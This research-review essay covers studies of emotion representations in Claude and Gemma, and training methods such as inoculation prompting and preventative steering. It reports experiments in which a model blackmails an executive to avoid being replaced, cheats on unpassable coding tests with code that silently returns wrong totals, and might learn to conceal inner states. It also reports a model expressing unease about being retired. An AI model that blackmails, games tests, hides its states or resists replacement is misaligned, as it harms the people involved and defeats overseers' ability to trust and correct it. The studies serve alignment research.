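GPT-2 kept its toxic neurons after preference training, but this does not necessarily mean that the model hides them. Two studies from spring 2026, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one of Google's Gemma, bear most directly on whether penalising displays of emotion teaches concealment. Neither found a model that had learned to hide anger, but both research teams warn that it could happen.

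### How the emotion vectors work

Sofroniew and colleagues built their 171 emotion vectors from 205,200 stories that Claude wrote, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion in other ways, such as having an angry homeowner smash a mug. The researchers used Claude's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They also removed the activation patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral conversations, because those patterns probably had little to do with emotion.

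The vectors track meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user mentioned taking. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive" were in the same group as "smug", "proud" and "triumphant", while "angry", "hostile" and "resentful" were in another. A developer who monitored only the "angry" vector might therefore miss the assistant's spite.

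Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, with newly generated stories. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the emotions' positions on it correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. This supports the idea that models learn to represent emotions in pretraining. Hollowell did not test whether Gemma's vectors affect its behaviour.

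Hollowell also found that the vectors are much better at picking out emotional passages than single words. In ordinary documents, just over half of the vectors peaked on a numeral, punctuation mark, space or minor grammatical word. Of the documents that activated the vectors most, 148 contained the emotion's name, but the peak fell on that name in only nine. An example of a vector peaking on a telling phrase is therefore weak evidence on its own.

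### Steering towards desperation and anger

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude with the vectors to see whether they affect its behaviour. In a blackmail test, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of the model because the final one was too aware of being tested to attempt blackmail.

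Without steering, the early snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation size raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

Adding a little of the "angry" vector also increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model stopped bargaining. At the highest strength, it emailed the whole company about the affair, writing "Let him BURN", and lost its leverage. This is closer to spite than the blackmail, which was a means of survival for Alex, because the email hurts the executive and gains Alex nothing.

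The researchers also gave Claude seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they went from strongly subtracting the "desperate" vector to strongly adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. One task was to add up lists of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula could give their totals. Claude sometimes wrote code that checked a few entries and then applied the formula, which would silently give wrong totals for other lists. It cheated on this task 30% of the time without steering, and every time with a moderate amount of "desperate" added.

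The steered model's reasoning on that task didn't sound desperate. Steering away from "calm" by the same amount also made it cheat every time, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A developer who penalised emotional language would have caught the outbursts but missed the cheating in the composed reasoning.

This is good evidence that an emotion representation can change a model's conduct without changing its tone. But the researchers induced the desperation themselves, so the experiment does not show that training ever produces this combination.

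### What post-training changed inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base model with the post-trained one on neutral and emotionally charged prompts to see what ordinary training does. They took their readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, where readings in an earlier test had predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87. The readings are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the activations point in the vector's direction. The table gives some of them in thousandths.

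| Emotion vector | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | −5.5 | −35.9 | −30.4 |
| Playful | −2.4 | −30.4 | −27.9 |
| Obstinate | 18.7 | −6.6 | −25.3 |
| Vindictive | −10.8 | −33.8 | −23.0 |
| Vengeful | −12.5 | −30.5 | −18.0 |
| Angry | −16.6 | −15.9 | +0.7 |
| Hurt | −3.4 | 20.4 | +23.8 |
| Sullen | −4.1 | 23.7 | +27.8 |
| Brooding | −13.6 | 26.7 | +40.3 |

Of the 171 vectors, post-training reduced the activation of "spiteful" the most and increased that of "brooding" the most. It therefore affected Claude's internal representations. If Claude had only learned not to display anger, the activation of "spiteful" would not have fallen.

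It's less clear that training against hostility caused the fall. "Playful" dropped almost as much as "spiteful", and the changes on neutral and charged prompts were very similar (correlation 0.90). This looks like a general move towards a more subdued character. Post-training also had many aims, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The "angry" reading hardly changed, which could mean that anger survived, but it was below zero in both models. Some of the anger that Claude represents is useful. The "angry" vector was active, for example, when Claude reasoned about and refused a request to get more money out of young, low-income players of a game with gambling-like features. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that a model with no negative emotion representations would fail to recognise situations that ought to concern it.

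The rise in "hurt", "sullen" and "brooding" could be interpreted in human terms, as the sulking of someone who may no longer lash out. Claude's replies don't suggest that it was hiding this. When a user asked how it felt about Anthropic eventually retiring it, the base model answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The post-trained model's reply was gloomier, in line with its readings, and said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

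These figures all depend on the vectors having meant the same thing before post-training as after it. The researchers took the vectors from the post-trained model and used them on both models, so the probe isn't out of date for the trained model. The readings for the base model, however, are right only if the assumption holds. In Hollowell's replication, a base model had a similar overall arrangement of emotions, but the replication used a different family of models, so it can't show how far Claude's own vectors moved.

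### Vectors for an emotion that a speaker is hiding

Ordinary emotion vectors come from stories in which characters show their emotions, so they may miss an emotion that a character is hiding. To look for hidden emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but shows another. They paired each of 15 emotions with the other 14, which gave 210 combinations of felt and displayed emotion, and generated 100 dialogues for each combination.

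Each dialogue has a short introduction describing a character's real feeling. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is privately desperate because the money would have paid medical bills. When a co-worker brings up the news, Cameron calmly praises the colleague and talks about next quarter, never revealing the desperation.

For each of 15 emotions, the researchers averaged Claude's activations over the words of speakers who were hiding it, then subtracted the average across all 15. Since the speakers hiding anger displayed 14 different emotions between them, the displayed emotions should mostly cancel out. The researchers hoped the result would represent the speaker's internal state.

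They instead found vectors that seem to represent covering up an emotion, which they called emotion deflection vectors. In a large collection of documents, the anger deflection vector was most active where people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that might well make them angry. The deflection vectors for negative emotions also made words for the hidden emotion more likely. Those for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people seldom have a reason to hide joy.

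Steering gave similar results. The researchers wrote scenes in which a man called David has an obvious reason to be upset and a friend offers help. In one, someone has threatened to kill him over a debt. Without steering, the model had David admit that he was afraid. With the deflection vector for fear added, David insisted that he was not afraid of anything. The result for anger was less clear-cut. In a scene where David's wife had been unfaithful, he was openly furious without steering. With the anger deflection vector added, he spoke of being hurt, replacing the anger with a softer feeling without denying it.

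The deflection vectors point in quite different directions from the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. When the researchers removed almost everything that the ordinary vectors could account for, about 80% of each deflection vector's length remained, and the remaining part still related to not expressing the emotion.

### Is Claude hiding anger when users insult it?

The researchers tested the vectors on prompts in which users attack the assistant, for example by calling it useless or threatening to have it shut down. Claude typically replied calmly, and during its replies the anger deflection vector was active while the ordinary "angry" vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a scammer stealing an elderly woman's life savings, Claude expressed its negative reaction openly and the deflection vector was inactive. Once the researchers had removed the overlap with the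 ordinary vectors, the deflection vector was also inactive on neutral statements and descriptions of peaceful evenings.

This is close to what someone worried about the spiteful assistant would expect. An insulted model writes a civil reply while something connected with unexpressed anger is active inside it. But the finding has at least two readings. Claude might contain a state that works like anger, along with something that stops it from showing. Or it might have learned from human writing what covering up anger looks like, and recognise that pattern in its own reply.

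Most of the evidence favours the second reading. In the blackmail test, adding an ordinary emotion vector could change what Claude did. If the anger deflection vector carried hidden anger, adding enough of it should have increased blackmail too, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the deflection vectors had small or insignificant effects. The anger deflection vector was active while Claude drafted its blackmail emails in polite, professional language, which is consistent with the vector representing coercion under a calm surface. But it was also active when Claude suspected that a programming test was faulty and wrote phrases like "let me rethink this", where hidden anger is an implausible explanation.

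The deflection vectors were also active on some strongly positive prompts, such as a user calling Claude the best assistant they had ever had. The researchers could not explain this and suggested that the vectors might also respond to something unrelated to hidden emotion. The test used only nine insulting prompts and five positive ones, so unrelated features of the prompts could easily have affected the results.

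The second reading still leaves a concern. If the model represents the assistant as a character who is covering up anger, that could affect how the character behaves elsewhere. The main question is whether the anger deflection vector distinguishes a character who is furious from one who is unbothered. Researchers could test this by writing two sets of scenes with the same insults and the same calm replies, describing the person replying as furious in one set and as a veteran nurse who stopped minding insults years ago in the other. If the vector is equally active in both sets, it detects only a mismatch between provocation and tone, and its activity during Claude's civil replies is weak evidence about concealment.

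### Emotions without a lasting mood

A person who hides their anger during an insulting meeting can still be angry at lunch. Sofroniew and colleagues found nothing in Claude that persists in this way. Their emotion vectors are local, meaning that they track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. In an example from Anthropic's public summary, the vectors follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to Claude's own when the story ends.

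The researchers looked for a lasting state by training a classifier to name a speaker's emotion from the model's activations. They used scenes in which the speaker showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The classifier was right 76% of the time when the speaker was hiding the emotion and 39% when the conversation had moved to a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues, though they could not rule out a lasting state that their methods miss.

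Claude uses the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in fiction. It has a separate set for the emotions of whoever is not currently speaking, which also works for any pair of speakers. This second set partly represents how the current speaker might react. For example, the vector for "the other speaker is angry" is most similar to the ordinary vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". These similarities suggest that Claude's default response to an angry user is closer to apology than to retaliation.

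These findings change what it would mean for the spiteful assistant to bottle up its anger. Conversations don't change the weights, so an insult in one conversation doesn't affect the next unless the developer has given the assistant a memory file or something similar. Within a conversation, the insult stays in the text, and the model can look back at it whenever it writes. An assistant could therefore do careless work for a user who insulted it 20 messages earlier, without having been in an angry state in between. The developer should test for this by comparing the assistant's later work in conversations with and without an insult near the start.

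Gross, who ran the amputation-film experiment, and the psychologist Amit Goldenberg assess the Claude findings in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. They argue that brain studies do not find one consistent pattern for each human emotion, because the same emotion produces different activity in different people and situations. A stable "fear" vector therefore looks to them more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like a state of fear. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether Claude suppresses its anger in Gross's original sense, because there is no emotional response to hold back. The vectors could still matter to a developer even if they represent only concepts, since the steering experiments show that adding the desperation vector can more than triple the rate of blackmail.

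### The warning about concealment

In their paper's closing discussion, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training models to suppress emotional expression may leave the negative representations in place and teach the models "to simply conceal their inner processes". They add that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. Anthropic's summary, which is similarly hedged, describes the possible result as a form of learned deception.

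The warning is a conjecture, because the researchers did not test whether penalising a model's emotional displays leads to concealment. Their argument has three steps, with different evidence for each.

A model's representations can plausibly survive a penalty on its outputs, since training GPT-2 against toxic output left its internal representations of toxicity largely intact. In Claude, though, post-training reduced the internal "spiteful" reading more than that of any other emotion.

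The claim that a model would learn to mask any remaining anger has less support. The deflection vectors show that Claude can represent masking, but any model trained on enough novels can do that. The claim depends on whether post-training made the assistant use this representation more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models using the ordinary vectors. Repeating the comparison with the deflection vectors would test this much more directly.

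The claim that masking would spread relies on an analogy with emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious more broadly. The analogy is imperfect because insecure code is obviously bad, whereas most people would want a civil answer to an insult, and giving one need not suggest a dishonest character.

Penalising anger could also backfire even if the model hides nothing. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm", it became more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Steering it away from these made it harsher. The developer of the spiteful assistant might therefore replace its spite with flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for honest disagreement, delivered warmly.

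### Training distress out of Gemma

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of despair, *Gemma Needs Help*, by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders. They gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer, often with no more than "No, that's not right. Try again." Another language model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high. After eight rounds, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B showed high frustration, compared with less than 1% for each non-Google model tested.

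Gemma's post-training seems to have increased its frustration. The researchers had base and post-trained models continue the same partly written answers from a neutral starting point. The post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for the base version. Post-training reduced frustration in two other model families, Qwen and OLMo.

Reassuring instructions helped, but 10.5% of replies still showed high frustration. The researchers then used DPO on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, training the model to prefer the calm reply in each pair over the frustrated one. The average share of highly frustrated replies across all their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. The share also fell on factual questions and ordinary chat requests, which the training had not covered. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

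The training taught Gemma to avoid spirals of despair but left it free to express regret. One preferred reply, which scored 0 for frustration, apologised at length and said that the model felt "terrible" about misleading the user.

Soligo and colleagues checked whether training had only hidden the distress. Their first evidence that it had not was that training only the later layers did little, as described earlier. Those layers should have been enough if training only had to change the wording. They also measured emotion inside the network by sorting about 1,200 words in Gemma's vocabulary under six basic emotions and calculating how strongly the activations at each layer favoured each group, compared with ordinary conversations. The original and retrained models processed the same frustrated replies, so any difference came from the training and not from calmer text. Averaged over 12 such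 conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and about 0.5 in the retrained model.

This is evidence against concealment, but the measure only detects how far the activations favour emotional words, which the training made less likely. It would miss distress that the model still represented in some way unconnected with those words. The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect reliably when the emotion in the text is the only reference point. But in Claude, the deflection vectors for negative emotions still raised the probability of words for the hidden emotion. If masking works the same way in Gemma, the measure should have detected some of it.

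In another test, the researchers took replies that were already deep in despair, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, and had the retrained model continue them. Its continuation was still highly frustrated in 38% of cases, about as often as the base model's. The training mostly stops Gemma from spiralling into despair but does not help it recover once it has. The model was not hiding its frustration here, since a model that had learned to mask distress would have continued calmly.

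Soligo and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to more capable models, which might be able to manage what they reveal in a way that Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest it can't. They write that a model that still had something like anger or disgust towards a user, but no longer expressed it, could act on it in unsafe and unpredictable ways. They are especially wary of training against emotion in a model's visible reasoning, because penalising what a model writes there can stop it mentioning a motive without changing its behaviour. They would prefer to prevent the instability earlier in training. Saunders also worked on the Claude study, so the two warnings are not independent.

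Gemma's despair is also a poor proxy for spite. Gemma mostly directed it at itself, and when another AI model tried to provoke various emotions in open-ended conversations, Gemma expressed more fear, depression and frustration than the other models tested, but not more anger.

A direct test would train two copies of the spiteful assistant, penalising spiteful replies to insults in one and giving the other the same amount of training on conversations without insults. Researchers would then build new emotion and deflection vectors for each copy, insult both, and ask each whether the insult had affected its answer. If the penalty teaches concealment, the penalised copy should keep its "spiteful" reading, show more anger deflection than the other copy, and deny being affected even when its work has suffered. If its spiteful and deflection readings both fall and its work is as good as before the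 insult, the penalty has done more than teach concealment.

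## Which training methods act on the source of a behaviour and not only its display?

People who reinterpret an insult end up less angry than people who only keep a straight face. Some recent training methods seem similar to reinterpretation because they do more than penalise the unwanted output. Such a method has probably changed the source of a behaviour if the behaviour also becomes rarer in situations unlike the training examples and a new prompt doesn't easily bring it back. The model's activations can provide further evidence.

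### Training on reasons, and on advice to other people

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, such as a blackmail scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this out, averaging results across three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained on the test itself, or something very like it. Claude generated thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then generated new replies with an added prompt instruction to think openly about ethical obligations, and deleted that instruction before training. The assistant still declined in these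 transcripts, but it was more likely to explain its decision in terms of its values.

Finally, they changed the situation so that the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more widely without human approval. The assistant explains the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

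| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines | 30 | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant declines and gives reasons | 29 | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

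The methods also differed on a separate automated audit, which covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios improved results on the tests but not on the audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the models compared. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. This can happen even if the model isn't hiding anything.

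Some of the trained model's reasoning resembles reappraisal. When it faces replacement in the blackmail test, it reasons that the company is following a legitimate process and that new leaders may have new priorities. Before the training, models that chose blackmail described the replacement as a threat to their goal. But the researchers did not examine activations, so they cannot show that the model evaluates the situation differently before it starts writing.

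The comparison with reappraisal describes the result but doesn't explain it. A plainer account is that, as with any training on outputs, many internal arrangements produce the same refusal, but fewer can produce a good explanation in hundreds of different dilemmas. This would account for why the advice data worked, even though nobody in it threatens the assistant and the assistant has no situation of its own to reinterpret.

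For the spiteful assistant, the weak method would be to collect thousands of insults and train on civil replies. The stronger method would be to train on conversations in which people ask for advice about someone who has provoked them. A decorator might ask whether to skimp on a rude client's second coat of paint, and the assistant would explain why secretly doing bad work is wrong, and how to complain or turn down the job. The developer would then test how the assistant treats users who insult it, a situation the training never covered.

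### Stories about staying calm

The Anthropic team that built the emotion vectors suggested starting earlier, in pretraining, by choosing text that shows people, and particularly AI characters, responding to adversity in a healthy way. They did not test this.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents that Claude had written to resemble ordinary pretraining text, then gave it a short course of chat training. They suspected that in the blackmail test the model was falling back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that suspicion. Training on documents discussing Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Benefits from this kind of training also persisted through later reinforcement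 learning.

About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, were about psychological health. Their AI characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed even-tempered in difficult conversations, and the narration described what went on in their minds. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many described only ordinary conversations with difficult users.

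It's not clear that the psychology was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The extra stories also made the training set larger, and in their experiments larger sets of documents produced less blackmail. A fair test would compare two equally long sets of stories about equally kind AIs, with only one set showing how the character deals with provocation.

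A developer could write such stories about insults. A story in which the AI seethes but answers politely would give the model an example of the concealment the developer wants to avoid. It would be safer to show an AI that isn't bothered, or one that says the remark was unfair and then does the work properly. Unlike filtering, this approach removes nothing from the training data.

The model may also learn about the character without fully adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think. Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5. An assistant could therefore accurately describe its character as one that doesn't hold grudges and still sometimes act as though it held one.

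### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Developers sometimes have to train on material that contains behaviour they don't want. For example, a developer may want an assistant to learn from transcripts of expert technical support in which some of the experts are snide to rude customers. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction such as "be nasty to the customer" to each training prompt, trains on the transcripts unchanged, and leaves the instruction out when people use the assistant. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published the method in October 2025, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

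Its logic follows from the gradient. When developers train a model to produce a given reply, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the reply. In the small model from the earlier worked example, where *p* = *σ*(*z*), the slope is

∂*L*/∂*z* = −(1 − *p*)

Suppose a snide reply has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The push towards snideness is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Because the instruction already makes a snide tone likely, training does less to make the model snide in general.

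The experiments mostly support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that the more bad behaviour an instruction drew out before training, the better it usually protected the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a base model ignored the instructions. Tan and colleagues found that "You are Bob" inoculated a model against learning to speak Spanish only after they had taught the model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish.

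Wichers and colleagues also ran the test closest to the spiteful assistant. They trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, then used an automated detector to score the model's own replies for harassment. Four of the five inoculation instructions reduced harassment compared with training normally and adding a safety instruction afterwards, and the model's replies became slightly more persuasive. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than "Write a harassing response", and an instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system failed. In early experiments, the protection seemed to weaken as training went on.

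Tan and colleagues used the method against emergent misalignment. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that normally causes it, such as insecure code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but hardly became malicious in other ways.

The method resembles asking an actor to play a villain, which leads no one to conclude that the actor is cruel. Giving volunteers in white bear experiments permission to fail is less similar, because the method works without anything like reactance in the model.

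However, inoculation often leaves the model able to produce the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other system prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that prompts could do so if they shared keywords with the inoculation instruction, copied its structure or even negated it. If the spiteful assistant's developer inoculated it with "you are vindictive", a business that later instructed it never to be vindictive might make it more vindictive.

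The inoculation instruction also has to work on the model. Riché and colleagues tried to keep a safety-trained model from learning hate speech, but the method failed because the model refused the instruction. They replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained to produce hate speech. They attached it, froze it, trained a second adapter on the actual task and then removed the first. This prevented the model from learning the hate speech. Across nine experiments, adapters gave the best average trade-offs between blocking a bad trait and keeping a good one, though the uncertainty was large. The original version of the adapter method also created fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting did.

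### Adding the trait during training

Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on the activations. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure for a trait they call "evil", meaning that a reply tries to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. They took a steering vector, here called a persona vector, *v*, from the model's own evil and non-evil replies. Ordinary steering would subtract it while the model answers users, but they added it at one layer during training:

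*h̃* = *h* + *εv*

Here *ε* sets how strongly the vector pushes the model towards cruelty. The model trains on cruel replies under this push, and the researchers then remove the vector. The resulting model is less cruel than one trained on the same replies without the push.

They compared this with inoculation prompting on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A second model scored its replies for evil from 0 to 100. To see how much useful learning each method blocked, they also trained on the evil data rewritten in capital letters. Writing in capitals is a harmless habit that the model should still pick up.

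| | No protection | Inoculation prompting | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Evil score after intensely evil data | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Effect on a model that was already very evil, compared with no protection | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |
| Share of capitals it learned to write | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Change in activations along the evil vector | +5.7 | +2.2 | −7.0 |

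Preventative steering and inoculation prompting protected an ordinary model about equally well, and both blocked about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil and the capitals. The third row matters most for the spiteful assistant, because that assistant is already spiteful. Preventative steering greatly reduced a trait that the model had learned earlier, while inoculation prompting barely reduced it. Inoculation prompting worked a little better with a single fixed instruction than with instructions drawn from a set of three. With the fixed instruction, it lowered a moderately evil model's score by 4.8 points more than unprotected training did, compared with 28.2 points more for steering.

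The last row is the best evidence here that a method changes something inside the model. After preventative steering, with the vector removed, the model's activations pointed less along the evil vector than they had before any training. Grant and colleagues traced this to the gradient. Without steering, training on the cruel replies pushed the activations further along the evil vector. With the vector added, the activations were already further along it than needed to fit the replies, so training pushed them back, and that change remained after the vector was removed.

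They then directly altered the gradient's component along the evil vector. When they forced it to always push away from evil, a model trained on evil data scored 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to push towards evil, a model trained on harmless data scored 97.7, though its replies also became much less coherent. When they deleted the component, the model trained on evil data still scored 89.6. So a model can learn the trait through other parts of the gradient, and a low reading on one vector doesn't show that the trait is gone.

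Psychology adds little here, because the gradient already explains the result. The nearest human practice might be exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. But a patient may learn that the fear was exaggerated, whereas the model's weights adjust to cancel a push that is later removed.

A developer could build a vector from vindictive and civil replies, then train the assistant on spiteful replies with the vector switched on. This would be an unusual way to train a product, and it needs careful checks afterwards. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the method to flattery and to making things up, in three models. It reduced both traits only partly, and at the strongest setting the models still scored at least 70% for making things up.

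Steering one model against making things up had a much larger effect on its refusals. The share of harmful requests that got past them fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, possibly because steering was undoing damage from the training data. Steering another model against flattery raised that share from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes. Each result comes from a single training run. Obvious checks for the assistant would be whether it still refuses harmful requests, disagrees with users when they are wrong, and recognises spite in a draft email.

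### How far the effects spread

These experiments cover harassment, hate speech and a general wish to cause suffering, but none tested whether a model retaliates when insulted. The Reddit model learned to be unpleasant to strangers who had done nothing to it, and Claude's blackmail was a means to an end. Spite that appears only under provocation might respond differently to training, particularly if the training data contain few provocations.

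There are also reasons to doubt that the gains generalise widely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, in December 2026, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which the same company had published seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues showed there that some data generalise much better than others on their tests and audit, but they say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and did not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

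The developer should therefore decide before training which situations to hold back for testing. If the training material covers insults from users, the tests could include a quarrel with another AI agent, a code rejection like the one that preceded the attack on Shambaugh, and a long task for someone who was rude at the start. A method that lowers spite only when users insult the model has done little more than the penalty would.

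Reading the assistant's explanations will not settle whether training changed the source of a behaviour or only its display, either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, good written reasons become weaker evidence about what produced a reply, including in a model trained to give them.
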